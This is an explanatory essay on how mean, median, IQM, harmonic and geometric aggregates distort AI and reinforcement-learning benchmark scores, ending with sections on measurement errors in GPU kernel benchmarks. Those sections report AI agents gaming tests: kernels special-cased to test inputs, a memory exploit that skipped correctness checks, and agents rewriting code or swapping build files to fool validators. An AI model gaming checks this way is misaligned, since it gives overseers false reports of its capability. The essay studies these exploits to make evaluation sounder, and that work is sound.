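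The pooled IQM trims across both runs and games because it sorts all the scores together. Suppose an algorithm scores 1 in nine out of ten runs on every game and 0 in the tenth. Its pooled IQM is 1, the same as for an algorithm that never fails. It would still be 1 if the failed runs scored −10, although the mean would drop from 0.9 to −0.1. An evaluator who wants to trim only across games can average each game's runs first and then take the IQM of those averages, which gives 0.9 when the failed runs score 0. But averages over a few runs are noisy, so this method may bring back some of the bias that made the median unattractive.

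Trimming across environments can also discard a real skill, as dropping *James Bond* would. If an algorithm learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* very well, that game would move from the bottom quarter of its scores to the top, but the IQM of a large suite would rise only slightly. Dropping the easiest and hardest games makes sense for comparing algorithms on ordinary games, but less sense for noticing a breakthrough.

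### Failures that few runs reveal

Keeping every run does not help if none of the runs failed. On PuddleWorld, another small test problem, about 5% of DQN's runs scored very badly, so a set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of containing no failures. Patterson and colleagues show one such set, where the estimated mean is far too high and several standard confidence intervals, including the bootstrap, miss the true value. The bootstrap only resamples the observed runs, so it cannot account for failures missing from them.

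One interval did include the true mean, because its formula makes few assumptions about the distribution. But it was so wide that detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took up to 1,000 runs, compared with 30 using the bootstrap. In the paper's example, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 for an accurate mean. Those numbers look too low as general advice. If 5% of runs fail, there is a 36% chance that a set of 20 contains no failures, and a 21% chance for a set of 30.

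Sometimes the task itself limits how low a failing program can score, before anyone chooses how to aggregate the scores. In Mountain Car, a program loses one point for every step it takes to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. Programs could originally take thousands of steps on their first attempt. A later version stops each attempt after 200 steps, so no attempt can score below −200. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps, and the shorter limits made its average look better and its runs look much more alike. With the 200-step limit, even a plain mean would hide how badly the stuck programs were doing.

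When the behaviour of each trained program matters, they suggest reporting a tolerance interval, a range that contains, with a stated confidence, a stated share of all the programs the algorithm would produce, such as 90%. As runs accumulate, this interval settles at the real spread of the results, whereas a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width. The tolerance interval's limits depend on the share the evaluator picks. A range meant to hold the central 90% of programs can leave out the bottom 5%, so failures as rare as those on PuddleWorld would be right at its edge.

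### Separate measures for spread and for the worst runs

An earlier proposal doesn't rely on one number to be both robust and sensitive to failure. In 2019, Chan and colleagues set out to measure the reliability of reinforcement learning algorithms separately from their performance. They measured ordinary spread with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles. Scores during training often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final level, so they considered the standard deviation inappropriate.

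But the interquartile range leaves out the tails, so they added a measure of risk, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst results. They applied both kinds of measure to differences between training runs, changes within a single run, and repeated attempts by a finished program. Within a run, they looked at the worst drops from one evaluation to the next and the worst falls from the program's best level so far, which can build up from many small losses.

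Comparing algorithms only by their median performance can hide differences in reliability. Researchers trained five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 runs per task. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, and their medians were about equal, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. Both were relatively unreliable when they repeated the same task after training. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

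The Atari half of this evidence is weaker because it rests on five training runs per game, so the worst fifth is a single run. Chan and colleagues also converted each task's results into ranks before averaging across tasks, because the tasks have different scales. The ranks show which algorithm had the worse bad runs, but not how much worse.

### A ranking that changed in 2026

The 2021 recommendations still shape how researchers report results. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) followed them in *SUN*, which introduces a method for exploring unfamiliar environments. SUN picks goals that are both rarely visited and within reach. The standard version multiplies a novelty score by a reachability score, and an additive version adds the two. Yang and colleagues compared several versions with older methods in 13 environments, with 20 training runs each. One of their measures was coverage, the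 share of the environment that the program had visited, averaged over training.

The table gives the coverage results but omits a random baseline, which came last in every column. The IQMs are published figures, and the means and medians are calculated from the published averages for each environment.

| Method | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN, standard | 0.802 | 0.870 | 0.860 |
| SUN, new goal considered at every step | 0.776 | 0.826 | 0.835 |
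| SUN, additive | 0.766 | 0.825 | 0.841 |
| SUN, one goal at a time per episode | 0.746 | 0.849 | 0.825 |
| AdaGoal (older method) | 0.714 | 0.858 | 0.787 |
| DISCOVER (older method) | 0.701 | 0.784 | 0.742 |

The standard version ranks first in every column. The additive version ranks second by IQM but fifth by median, because some of its training runs collapsed in the two hardest mazes and the IQM trims those runs away. AdaGoal, which is weak but stable, moves from fifth by IQM to second by median.

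The collapsed runs affected the median more than the IQM, even though the median has a higher breakdown point and should be less sensitive to a few bad runs. This happened because the median was taken over environments, after averaging the runs in each one, and the collapsed runs had already lowered two of those averages. The IQM pools the individual runs, so the collapsed ones fall in the bottom quarter, which it discards.

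Even so, the median reflected only one of the two collapses, and almost by chance. In the PointMaze-H maze, the additive version averaged 0.774, against 0.939 for the standard version. This moved the maze from above the middle of the additive version's 13 results to below it, which lowered the median from about 0.869 to 0.825. Without that shift, the additive version would have ranked second by median. The more severe collapse, to an average of 0.091 in AntMaze-H, did not affect the median, because that maze would have been below it anyway. The mean counts both collapses in full and ranks the additive version third.

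Yang and colleagues defend the IQM as a measure of typical performance that neither tail drives, which is a fair description. But someone choosing between the two versions for a difficult maze, with the budget for one training run, would need to know about the collapses. Readers can find the collapses in the appendix, which gives the other aggregates and the results for each environment.

### How much a performance profile can settle

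If every aggregate leaves something out, evaluators could show the whole distribution instead. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this in the form of a performance profile, a curve that gives the share of runs above each possible score. For M tasks with N runs each, its height at a score τ is

(number of scores greater than τ) / (M × N)

Readers can find most of the aggregates on the same graph. The curve crosses 50% at the median of the pooled scores. If no score is negative, the area under the curve is the mean, and the area between the curve and the 100% line, up to the target score, is the optimality gap.

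A profile can settle some comparisons without a choice between aggregates. If one algorithm's curve is never below another's and is higher somewhere, that algorithm has at least as large a share of runs above every threshold, so the mean, median and IQM of its pooled scores will never be lower than the other's. Bickel and Lehmann require this of any measure of location.

But such clear dominance is rare when there are many tasks. On Atari, IQN seems better than Rainbow at thresholds of twice the human level and above, and worse below that, so the choice between them depends on whether someone wants superhuman play or fewer weak games. The curves for DreamerV2 and M-IQN cross several times. The graph shows these conflicts, but anyone ranking the algorithms on a leaderboard still has to decide which scores matter most.

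Profiles also make rare failures easy to overlook. One run can move the curve by at most 1/(M × N). Agarwal and colleagues consider this an advantage because it limits the influence of outliers. With 260 scores, a single catastrophic run lowers part of the curve by 0.4 percentage points, about the thickness of a drawn line. If the horizontal axis starts at zero, a run that scored −10 looks the same as one that scored 0. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a version that stretches the axis where most runs lie, which makes small differences easier to see but compresses the tails further.

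Pooling runs across tasks also hides whether failures are concentrated in one task or spread across many. Suppose two algorithms play ten games, ten times each. The first scores 0 in all ten runs of one game and 1 in every other run. The second scores 0 in one run of each game and 1 in the other nine. Their performance profiles, pooled means, IQMs and optimality gaps are identical. But a user can avoid the first algorithm's failures by not using it for that one game, whereas the second might fail in any game.

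A separate distribution of scores for each environment would distinguish the two, if there were enough runs to draw it. Patterson and colleagues plot one for DQN on Mountain Car, using 1,000 trained copies. The mean score is about −425, but the most likely score is about −450, and a smaller group of copies reaches about −250. Training that many copies was practical because the problem is small.

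## How do a few large successes distort the scores of AI agents?

Many scores for AI agents, like Atari scores, have no upper limit. An agent can earn any amount of profit, make a program any number of times faster, or win a bet at very long odds. But its losses are usually limited. A vending business that starts with $500 can lose about $500, a program the agent slows down has a speedup between 0 and 1, and a $1 bet can lose only $1. The most extreme scores are therefore nearly always successes, and they pull the mean upwards.

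One large success can dominate an agent's mean score when the score is speedup, the old running time divided by the new one. An agent that makes one program 1,000 times faster and leaves the other 99 unchanged has a mean speedup of about 11. Pass-or-fail scores avoid this problem because one task in 100 can add at most 0.01 to the mean.

### Three means of the same two speedups

The GSO example from Shetty and colleagues, with one workload ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster, gives very different results under the three usual means:

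arithmetic mean = (0.1 + 1,000) / 2 ≈ 500

geometric mean = √(0.1 × 1,000) = 10

harmonic mean = 2 / (1/0.1 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.2

The harmonic mean of the speedups is the speedup in total running time if all the workloads took equally long at the start. Suppose n workloads each took b seconds, for a total of nb. A workload with speedup s now takes b/s seconds, so the new total is the sum of the b/s values. Dividing the old total by the new one cancels b and leaves n divided by the sum of the 1/s values, which is the harmonic mean.

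The arithmetic mean also gives a change in total time, but for workloads that take equally long after the agent's changes. If each workload now takes one second, they used to take 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, so their total time has fallen from 1,000.1 seconds to 2, a 500-fold improvement. Few users have such a mix of work, because the mix depends on what the agent happened to speed up.

Most real workloads have different running times before the agent changes them. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up scientific programs, shows that in general the overall speedup is the harmonic mean of the workloads' speedups, each weighted by its share of the old running time. If the workload that slowed down used to take one second and the other took 1,000, the total falls from 1,001 seconds to 11. The user's work finishes 91 times faster, but the unweighted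 harmonic mean is still 0.2.

The geometric mean averages proportional changes, so a tenfold speedup cancels a tenfold slowdown. It doesn't measure total time. If one one-second workload became ten times faster and another became ten times slower, together they would take 10.1 seconds instead of 2, but the geometric mean of their speedups would be 1. The advantage of the geometric mean is that the speed of the original programs doesn't affect how agents rank. If one task's original program had been twice as fast, every agent's speedup on that task would halve, and every agent's geometric mean would fall by the same factor. Under the harmonic mean, the same change could reorder the agents.

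### Slowdowns under the harmonic mean

The harmonic mean limits the effect of large speedups. If an agent makes one of ten equal workloads infinitely fast, the harmonic mean speedup is only 1.11, because the other nine still take as long as before.

The harmonic mean limits the effect of one large speedup, but not of one large slowdown. Suppose nine workloads become twice as fast and the tenth becomes 100 times slower. The median speedup is 2, the arithmetic mean 1.80 and the geometric mean 1.18, but the harmonic mean is 0.096. If the slowdown is real, 0.096 is the right answer for someone who runs all ten, because workloads that took one second each now take 104.5 seconds in total. If another process was using the machine during that one test, a single bad timing has made a good program look ten times slower. The harmonic mean has a breakdown point of zero, like the arithmetic mean.

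Shetty and colleagues wanted this asymmetry because they cared more about slowdowns than about large gains on minor tests. They also considered a geometric mean with a penalty for variation, exp(μ − γσ²/2), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the logarithms of the speedups and γ sets the size of the penalty. They rejected it because it penalises large gains too. With γ = 1, two workloads with speedups of 1 and 1,000 score 0.08, which looks like a severe slowdown even though neither got slower.

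A good harmonic mean doesn't guarantee that every workload improved. Liu and colleagues point out that speedups of 0.75 and 1,000 have a harmonic mean of about 1.50, so a benchmark that forbids slowdowns needs a separate rule. Such slowdowns were rare in their data. Of 175 programs that were at least 1.25 times faster overall, eight were slower on at least one workload, and every repeated timing confirmed the slowdown for only one of those eight. All 107 programs that were at least twice as fast overall improved on every workload.

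### One large success under the geometric mean

Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept the geometric mean in *FORMULACODE*, a benchmark of 957 tasks from scientific Python projects, with an average of about 265 workloads per task. If an agent's change fails the correctness tests for a workload, its speedup on that workload counts as 1. They tested seven combinations of a 2025 model and agent software on a subset of 108 tasks. The agents' overall speedups ranged from 1.035 to 1.099, compared with 1.104 for the human experts.

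When scores are this close to 1, a single large success can change the ranking. If the 108 tasks counted equally, an agent that sped up one task a hundredfold and left the others unchanged would have a geometric mean speedup of 1.044, enough to beat the lowest-scoring agent.

A second measure, called advantage, subtracts the expert's speedup from the agent's on each workload. The two measures put different agents first. Claude 4.0 Sonnet running in the OpenHands software ranks first by advantage but sixth by speedup, while the same model in Terminus 2 ranks first by speedup and fourth by advantage. Sehgal and colleagues explain that large gains on easier tasks have too much influence on the overall speedup. Experts tend to make large gains on those tasks too, so subtracting their speedup removes much of the effect. It is unclear exactly how the overall advantage is calculated, because the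 paper defines it as a geometric mean of the differences. Some differences are negative, and the geometric mean has no general definition for negative numbers.

A third measure is meant to reward consistency by dividing the advantage by the combined spread of the agent's and expert's speedups. But all seven agents did worse than the experts, so their advantages were negative, and dividing a negative number by a larger spread brings it closer to zero. If two agents have the same shortfall, the more erratic one scores better. Qwen 3 Coder in OpenHands had the third-smallest shortfall but the worst score on this measure. If the published figures follow the formula, its speedups also had the smallest spread.

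### Scoring the share of time saved

Accelerate Bench has 32 tasks, and an agent's score on each is the share of the original running time that it saved. A program twice as fast as the original scores 0.5, one ten times as fast scores 0.9, and one 100 times as fast scores 0.99. An incorrect or slower program scores 0. Each task therefore contributes at most 1/32 to the average, as in a pass-or-fail benchmark, but small gains still earn some credit.

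Liu and colleagues show that this average always ranks agents in the same order as the harmonic mean of their speedups. For a speedup s, the share of time saved is r = 1 − 1/s. Averaging over tasks gives

mean of r = 1 − mean of 1/s

and the harmonic mean is 1 divided by the mean of 1/s, so

harmonic mean = 1 / (1 − mean of r)

The harmonic-mean speedup rises whenever the mean fraction of time saved, r, rises, so both measures rank agents in the same order. For example, an agent that saves 50% of the time on average has a harmonic-mean speedup of 2.

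The proof requires incorrect and slower programs to count as a speedup of 1. A program that is 100 times slower then lowers the harmonic mean no more than an unchanged one does. This rule suits users who will time the new program and go back to the old one if it is slower. For incorrect programs, the rule works only if users also notice the error.

The table shows five of the 16 agents in the November 2026 results. The harmonic means follow from the published scores. The last three columns give the share of tasks on which the agent's program was correct and achieved at least the speedup in the column heading.

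| Model | Time saved | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | 1.25× | 2× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.07 | 3.83 | 100% | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 2.46 | 3.94 | 84% | 69% | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 1.97 | 2.42 | 78% | 50% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 1.74 | 2.47 | 69% | 41% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% | 1.61 | 1.92 | 75% | 25% | 3% |

Opus 5.5 overtakes Sonnet 5.5 when agents are ranked by geometric mean, because its successes were larger. This happens even though its provider's safety system stopped three of its runs, which count as no speedup. Kimi K3 rises from seventh of 16 to third. Each agent had only one run per task, and when Liu and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark with two of the agents, the agents' scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 percentage points. The order of agents a few points apart is therefore uncertain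 under any of these measures.

Much of the difference between the measures comes from a few tasks where very large gains are possible. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the best program for solving a large system of equations was 89 times faster than the original. That result alone would add about 2.8 to the arithmetic mean of the speedups over 32 tasks, but only about three percentage points to the average time saved. This task and a text-generation task accounted for 22% of the 12 agents' total credit for time saved. When Liu and colleagues scored the logarithm of the speedup instead, as the geometric mean does, the two tasks accounted for 38%.

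An extreme shortfall can also sharply lower the harmonic mean, as the same task shows. Liu and colleagues tried measuring each program against the best one any agent had written for its task. Kimi K3's equation solver was incorrect, so they counted it as unimproved, which made it 89 times slower than the best. Kimi K3's harmonic mean fell to 0.21, about half the next-lowest agent's, and this one task contributed nearly three-fifths of the sum of reciprocals used to calculate it.

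Very large speedups are also hard to measure precisely, because the new running time is so short. In one optimised program, the standard deviation of repeated timings was typically 34% of their mean, compared with 3.5% for the original. With that much variation, a hundredfold speedup could easily be measured as 75-fold or 150-fold, although the share of time saved would stay close to 99%.

### How widely real speedups vary

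*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives coding agents chains of 5 to 15 programming jobs, each starting from the code the agent left after the previous one. In 18 of the 69 chains, every job is to speed up a different part of an existing library. Nine models attempted each chain four times and produced 3,837 correct results on these speedup jobs. The median speedup was 3.71x, the geometric mean was 4.11x and the largest was 215x. A quarter of the results were below 2.08x, and a tenth were above 13.3x.

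The median and geometric mean are close because the speedups are nearly symmetric on a logarithmic scale. Zeng and colleagues don't report an arithmetic mean, but a lognormal distribution with the same geometric mean and quartiles would have an arithmetic mean of about 6.3. Its 90% quantile would be 13.4, almost exactly the observed value. The fit is bad only in the far tail, where the lognormal distribution predicts about 0.05 results above 200 in a sample of this size, but three models each had one.

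A speedup of 215 adds less than 0.06 to the arithmetic mean of 3,837 results, but it matters much more in a smaller comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved it in a chain of six jobs on software for 5G networks, where it had at most 24 results. That speedup adds about 9 to the mean of those results, which is more than the chain's median speedup of 8.1 across all models. It is also less unusual in that chain than in the full data set, because the reference solution for one of the six jobs is 37.6 times faster than the original.

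Each of the 3,837 results is itself a geometric mean over several functions, and any function that became slower counts as unchanged. In GSO's example, this rule would change the speedups from 0.1 and 1,000 to 1 and 1,000, raising their geometric mean from 10 to 32. An agent that speeds up one function therefore gets the same score whether it slows down another or leaves it unchanged.

### What a threshold discards

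Multi-step SWE's main score counts a job as a success if the code is correct and its speedup exceeds that of the reference solution, and as a failure otherwise. A speedup of 215 earns the same credit as one that barely passes, so no single result can dominate the score.

The drawback is that near misses look like complete failures. In 88.2% of the speed jobs that did not earn credit, the agent produced correct code that was too slow to pass. The required speedups range from 1.2 to 37.6 times, so a program that is 1.3 times faster can pass one job while a program 37 times faster fails another. To complete a chain, an agent must pass every job in it, so a large speedup on one job can't make up for narrowly missing the threshold on another. GPT-6 Astra had slightly higher typical speedups than Gemini 4 Argon (a geometric mean of 4.1 against 3.7), but it completed only 5.6% of its attempts at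 the speed chains, compared with 16.7% for Gemini.

GSO compares the agent's code with a human developer's and requires at least 95% of the developer's speed. Agents get no extra credit for surpassing the developer, so the score leaves out successes that researchers might want to know about. In one task, o4-mini rewrote an image parser to read only the essential metadata instead of decompressing whole frames, while the developer had only added a simple check. Shetty and colleagues call the agent's approach fundamentally superior, but it earned the same credit that a solution 5% slower than the developer's would have earned.

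A threshold limits how much one task can affect the benchmark score, but the choice of mean still determines how much one workload can affect the task's result. GSO applies its threshold to the harmonic mean over a task's workloads. If an agent's code ran at 0.1 times the speed of the developer's on one workload and 1,000 times on another, its harmonic mean would be 0.2 and it would fail. With a geometric mean, it would score 10 and pass easily.

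Reporting several thresholds recovers some of the lost information, as performance profiles do in reinforcement learning. In GSO's 2025 results, Claude 4.0 produced correct code in 70% of tasks but reached 95% of the developer's speed in fewer than 5%. In the Accelerate Bench table, GPT-6.1 Terra is ahead of Kimi K3 at the threshold of 1.25 times the original speed but well behind it at thresholds of 2 times and above.

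### Profit over five runs

Benchmarks that measure profit usually have far fewer results to average. The table shows the six highest mean scores in the original Vending-Bench. Each model had five runs, and the human participant had one.

| Participant | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 |
| Human | $844.05 | $844.05 |
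| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 |

Sonnet's mean of $2,218 combines three runs that grew with two that didn't. Those two must have ended between $476 and the starting $500, so the three that grew averaged about $3,370. For o3-mini, the four runs that grew averaged $1,041.

o3-mini lost money less often than Sonnet, but that doesn't make it the safer choice. Its one losing run lost $131, while neither of Sonnet's lost more than $24. An owner who could afford to lose $24 would have good reason to prefer Sonnet, which also has the higher mean. But the evidence is thin, because each model had only five runs. Backlund and Petersson also caution that the human's single run had fewer chances to go badly than a model's five.

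Sonnet's best run, the most successful in the benchmark, made no profit in cash. Only one run by either Sonnet or o3-mini ended with more than the initial $500 in cash, and it was a different run. Net worth includes unsold stock at its wholesale price, and in its best run Sonnet kept ordering new products instead of restocking the machine from storage, so much of the run's score consisted of goods that no customer had bought.

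Vending-Bench 2 counts only money, so a full storeroom no longer raises the score. But the headline score is still an average of five runs. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year. An agent that earned that much once and ended with nothing in the other four runs would average $12,600, the same as an agent that earned $12,600 every time.

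Profits can vary just as much when the environment stays the same. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the same model, trading on the same market data, produced dramatically different returns from run to run. Its decisions changed even with its randomness setting at zero. They therefore had models write trading programs, which run the same way every time. This removes the variation in trading, but it measures how well a model designs a strategy instead of how well it trades. The model can also still write different programs on different attempts.

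### Long-shot bets

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns et al., 2025) tests how well models forecast events in prediction markets, where a Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, converts forecasts into an average return by betting $1 in every market on the side the model considers underpriced. If a contract costs $0.02, the $1 stake buys 50 of them and pays $50 if the bet wins. One such win adds 0.50 to the average over 100 markets, where 1.00 means breaking even.

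Luck alone can produce a wide range of scores. Suppose a model makes 100 unrelated bets at $0.02 and each has exactly a 2% chance of winning. Its expected average return is 1.00, but there is a 13% chance that it wins nothing and a 32% chance that its average is 1.50 or more.

A small difference between two forecasts can decide which model receives the $50. If one model forecasts a 3% chance and another 1%, the first bets on Yes and the second on No. If the event happens, this market makes their average returns over 100 markets differ by 0.50. Prophet Arena also uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). This market makes the two models' Brier scores over the same 100 markets differ by only 0.0004.

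The published results cover 1,367 events and 72,136 markets, up to October 2025. Among the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight, GPT-5 had the highest average return, at 0.943, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.909, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.883, Grok-4 at 0.864 and Llama-4-Scout at 0.805. All five lost money on average. GPT-5 also had the best Brier score, but Grok-4 ranked second on Brier score and fourth on return.

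A single long shot can't explain this ranking. If all markets count equally, as the definition of average return implies, a $50 win adds only 0.0007 to the average over 72,136 markets. Gemini would need about 38 more such wins to catch up with Claude. But many markets belong to the same event, such as one market for each team that might win a championship, so the benchmark contains far fewer independent results than markets.

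Claude's second place is also uncertain. Its 95% interval, 0.909 ± 0.101, is about twice as wide as those of the other four models and overlaps all of them. A moderate number of large payouts could make the interval this wide, and Yang and colleagues attribute the wide intervals in general to how payouts depend on market prices. The averages and intervals don't show whether long shots put Claude ahead of Gemini and Grok. An evaluator could check by recalculating the ranking without each model's largest payouts, or by comparing the models separately on contracts that cost less than $0.10.

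## When is an extreme result a measurement error?

Recalculating a ranking without the largest payouts shows how much the ranking depends on them, but not whether they are correct. The previous section's comparison of averages also assumed that the large successes were real. If a program looks 100 times faster only because the timer stopped too early, every average of its speedups is wrong, and a robust average only makes the error harder to see. Before choosing an aggregate, evaluators have to check the run's code and logs and how the test measured the result.

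Much of the published experience with such errors comes from GPU kernels, small programs that perform a calculation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics chip. KernelBench, a Stanford University benchmark, has 250 main tasks. In each, a model receives working code that uses PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and has to write a faster kernel with the same output. The evaluation software compares the two outputs on test inputs and times both programs.

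### Faulty tasks in KernelBench

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, removed 45 of the 250 tasks before using the benchmark in early 2025. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* gives the criteria. One was that all of a task's correct outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01. The software accepted any output within 0.01 of the reference, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed such a task. METR also removed tasks whose answers barely depended on the input, such as averaging the output of a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive shares adding up to 1. The average is always 1/n, so a kernel can skip the calculation.

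METR also dropped 17 solutions that used several "streams" (queues of work on the chip) because it couldn't time them properly. It read the code and found one more result that was "way too fast". That kernel had probably received the block of memory where the reference program had just left the correct answer.

The size of a speedup doesn't show whether it is real. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learned to create extra streams, which made the timer record an 18-fold speedup although the calculation was no faster. On another task, the same system achieved a real 64-fold speedup. The reference code multiplied by a full matrix whose entries were zero except on the diagonal, while the new kernel multiplied each row by one number. A rule that discarded all speedups above 50 would keep the fake result and delete the real one. Valid results can also vary widely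 between runs. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), one model's speedups ranged from 0.51 to 100 over 20 runs of the same task because it chose different algorithms.

Physical limits are a better guide than a cut-off. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which describes the revised benchmark, gives the example of multiplying two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can perform at most 990 trillion a second, so any time below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong. This check catches impossible results, but a fake twofold speedup would usually pass it. The lab therefore also recommends inspecting all high-scoring outputs by hand.

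The lab repaired tasks where it could instead of removing them. Dozens had run for only microseconds, so the timer mostly measured the overhead of starting the kernel. Enlarging the input of one test raised its running time from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The lab also kept some of the odd-looking operations that METR had flagged, because real programs use them.

### Average speedups after the repairs

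In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed that its "AI CUDA Engineer" produced kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Outsiders could not confirm the speedups, and within days the company apologised. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the company's statement that the system had found a memory exploit, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

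The amended paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), credits a Twitter user with finding the exploit. The team used KernelBench's tasks without filtering them, and describes sanity checks on its top kernels. The median speedup across all 250 tasks was 1.34, so the headline figures were not typical.

Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). They also ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the original tasks. The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks they considered contaminated.

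Their list of contaminated tasks has 88 entries, about 60 of which are there only because an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the reference code inefficient. One of these is the diagonal-matrix task. Lange and colleagues present a 51-fold speedup on it as an example of cheating, while Li and colleagues present their 64-fold speedup as a success. The shortcut is mathematically correct for every diagonal matrix. Someone who had been running the slow code would get the full speedup, but the result is weak evidence that the system can beat a competent engineer. The drop to 1.49 therefore comes partly from correcting errors and partly from changing what is measured.

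*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a problem that no search for outliers would have revealed. After it changed both the correctness tests and the PyTorch baseline code, the geometric mean speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means that its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch.

The most extreme result was a 374-fold speedup on ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were never negative, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5's kernel returned the input unchanged if it had the exact dimensions used in the test, and did the calculation properly otherwise. A hidden test with negative inputs exposed the shortcut. By itself, this result would add about 3.7 to the arithmetic mean speedup of the 100 tasks in its group, or raise their geometric mean by about 6%.

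But the baseline mattered more. Earlier tests had left off a one-line PyTorch setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster but slightly less precise. On tasks that chain several operations together, turning it on cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85. The slow baseline had inflated many ordinary results, so removing the largest ones would have left most of the error in place.

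Measurement errors in these tests also tend to favour the model. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) compared KernelBench's original correctness check with a stricter one. The original check accepted 1,487 kernels that the stricter one rejected, and rejected only 14 that the stricter one accepted.

Keeping the best of many attempts makes an extreme result more likely to be a measurement error. METR gave most models 300 attempts per task and kept the fastest correct kernel. If each attempt had a one-in-1,000 chance of passing with a spuriously fast time, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one such result in 300 attempts, and it would probably be selected.

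### Broken tests, infrastructure failures and exploits

How an evaluator should handle a false result depends on its cause. A broken test gives a meaningless score even when the system behaves normally. Three KernelBench tasks have a correct output of zero for every input, so a kernel that only returns zeros could record a speedup of 30 to 200 times. Hidden tests can't catch this, because the output is correct. The evaluator has to repair or drop such a task for every model and then recalculate all the scores.

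An evaluator should rerun a test disrupted by an infrastructure failure, such as a lost connection or another program slowing down the machine, but should first check that the system being tested did not cause the failure. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write kernels, isolated each test because a kernel that accessed memory illegally could crash the whole training process. If one kernel's crash interrupts the tests of others, the evaluator should rerun the interrupted tests and count the kernel that crashed as a failure.

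In an exploit, the agent takes advantage of a weakness in the test. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent software on speeding up 12 large programs. Some of the first speedups, including 107.9-fold, 110-fold and 492.8-fold, were far higher than ordinary optimisation could explain. In one case, the agent had studied how the validation program worked and rewritten the code to suit it. Cui and colleagues discarded the 110-fold result, for which the agent had substituted files produced by the build. They reran six other cases with explicit rules against shortcuts and got speedups of 1.0-fold to 13.1-fold.

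It isn't always clear what counts as an exploit. Engineers often tune a program for the data it will process, and Cui and colleagues accept that this can be good practice. They would give credit only if the method still works when equivalent data replace the test data, and the ReLU shortcut does not.

A result that an agent gets through an exploit doesn't show how well the agent optimises code, but it is evidence of how the agent behaves. It should count as no improvement in the capability score, and the evaluator should describe it in a report on behaviour. Deleting it would treat an agent that cheated the same as one whose server crashed. Cui and colleagues saw shortcuts most often with GPT-5.5 and once with Kimi K2.6, but found none in the runs they examined from GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. Their audit was small, so they don't present these findings as measured rates.

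Measuring how often models exploit tests requires a benchmark designed for that purpose. *EvilGenie* (2025), one such benchmark, found explicit exploitation by two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. The prompt can affect the rate. Two AI models and a manual review found four exploits among the kernels that had passed all of KernelBench-Verified's tests. Those exploits disappeared when the researchers hid the test inputs from the models that wrote the kernels and had them write new ones.

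### False alarms about rare failures

In safety testing, the extreme result is usually a reported failure, and the report may be wrong. Evaluators often have another AI model judge whether each run was harmful, since there are too many runs for people to read.

Suppose an agent causes harm in 0.01% of its runs, and a judge catches every harmful run but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a million runs, the judge flags 100 harmful runs and about 1,000 harmless ones. About ten in eleven flags are false, and the share of flagged runs is about eleven times the true failure rate.

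If r is the true failure rate, s the share of failures the judge catches and f the share of harmless runs it flags, then

share of flags that are real = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

With a failure rate of 1%, about 91% of the same judge's flags would be correct. In a trial with equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs, only about one flag in 1,000 would be false, so the judge would look almost perfect. The judge's error rates are the same in each case, but when failures are rare, the small share of harmless runs it wrongly flags can outnumber the failures.

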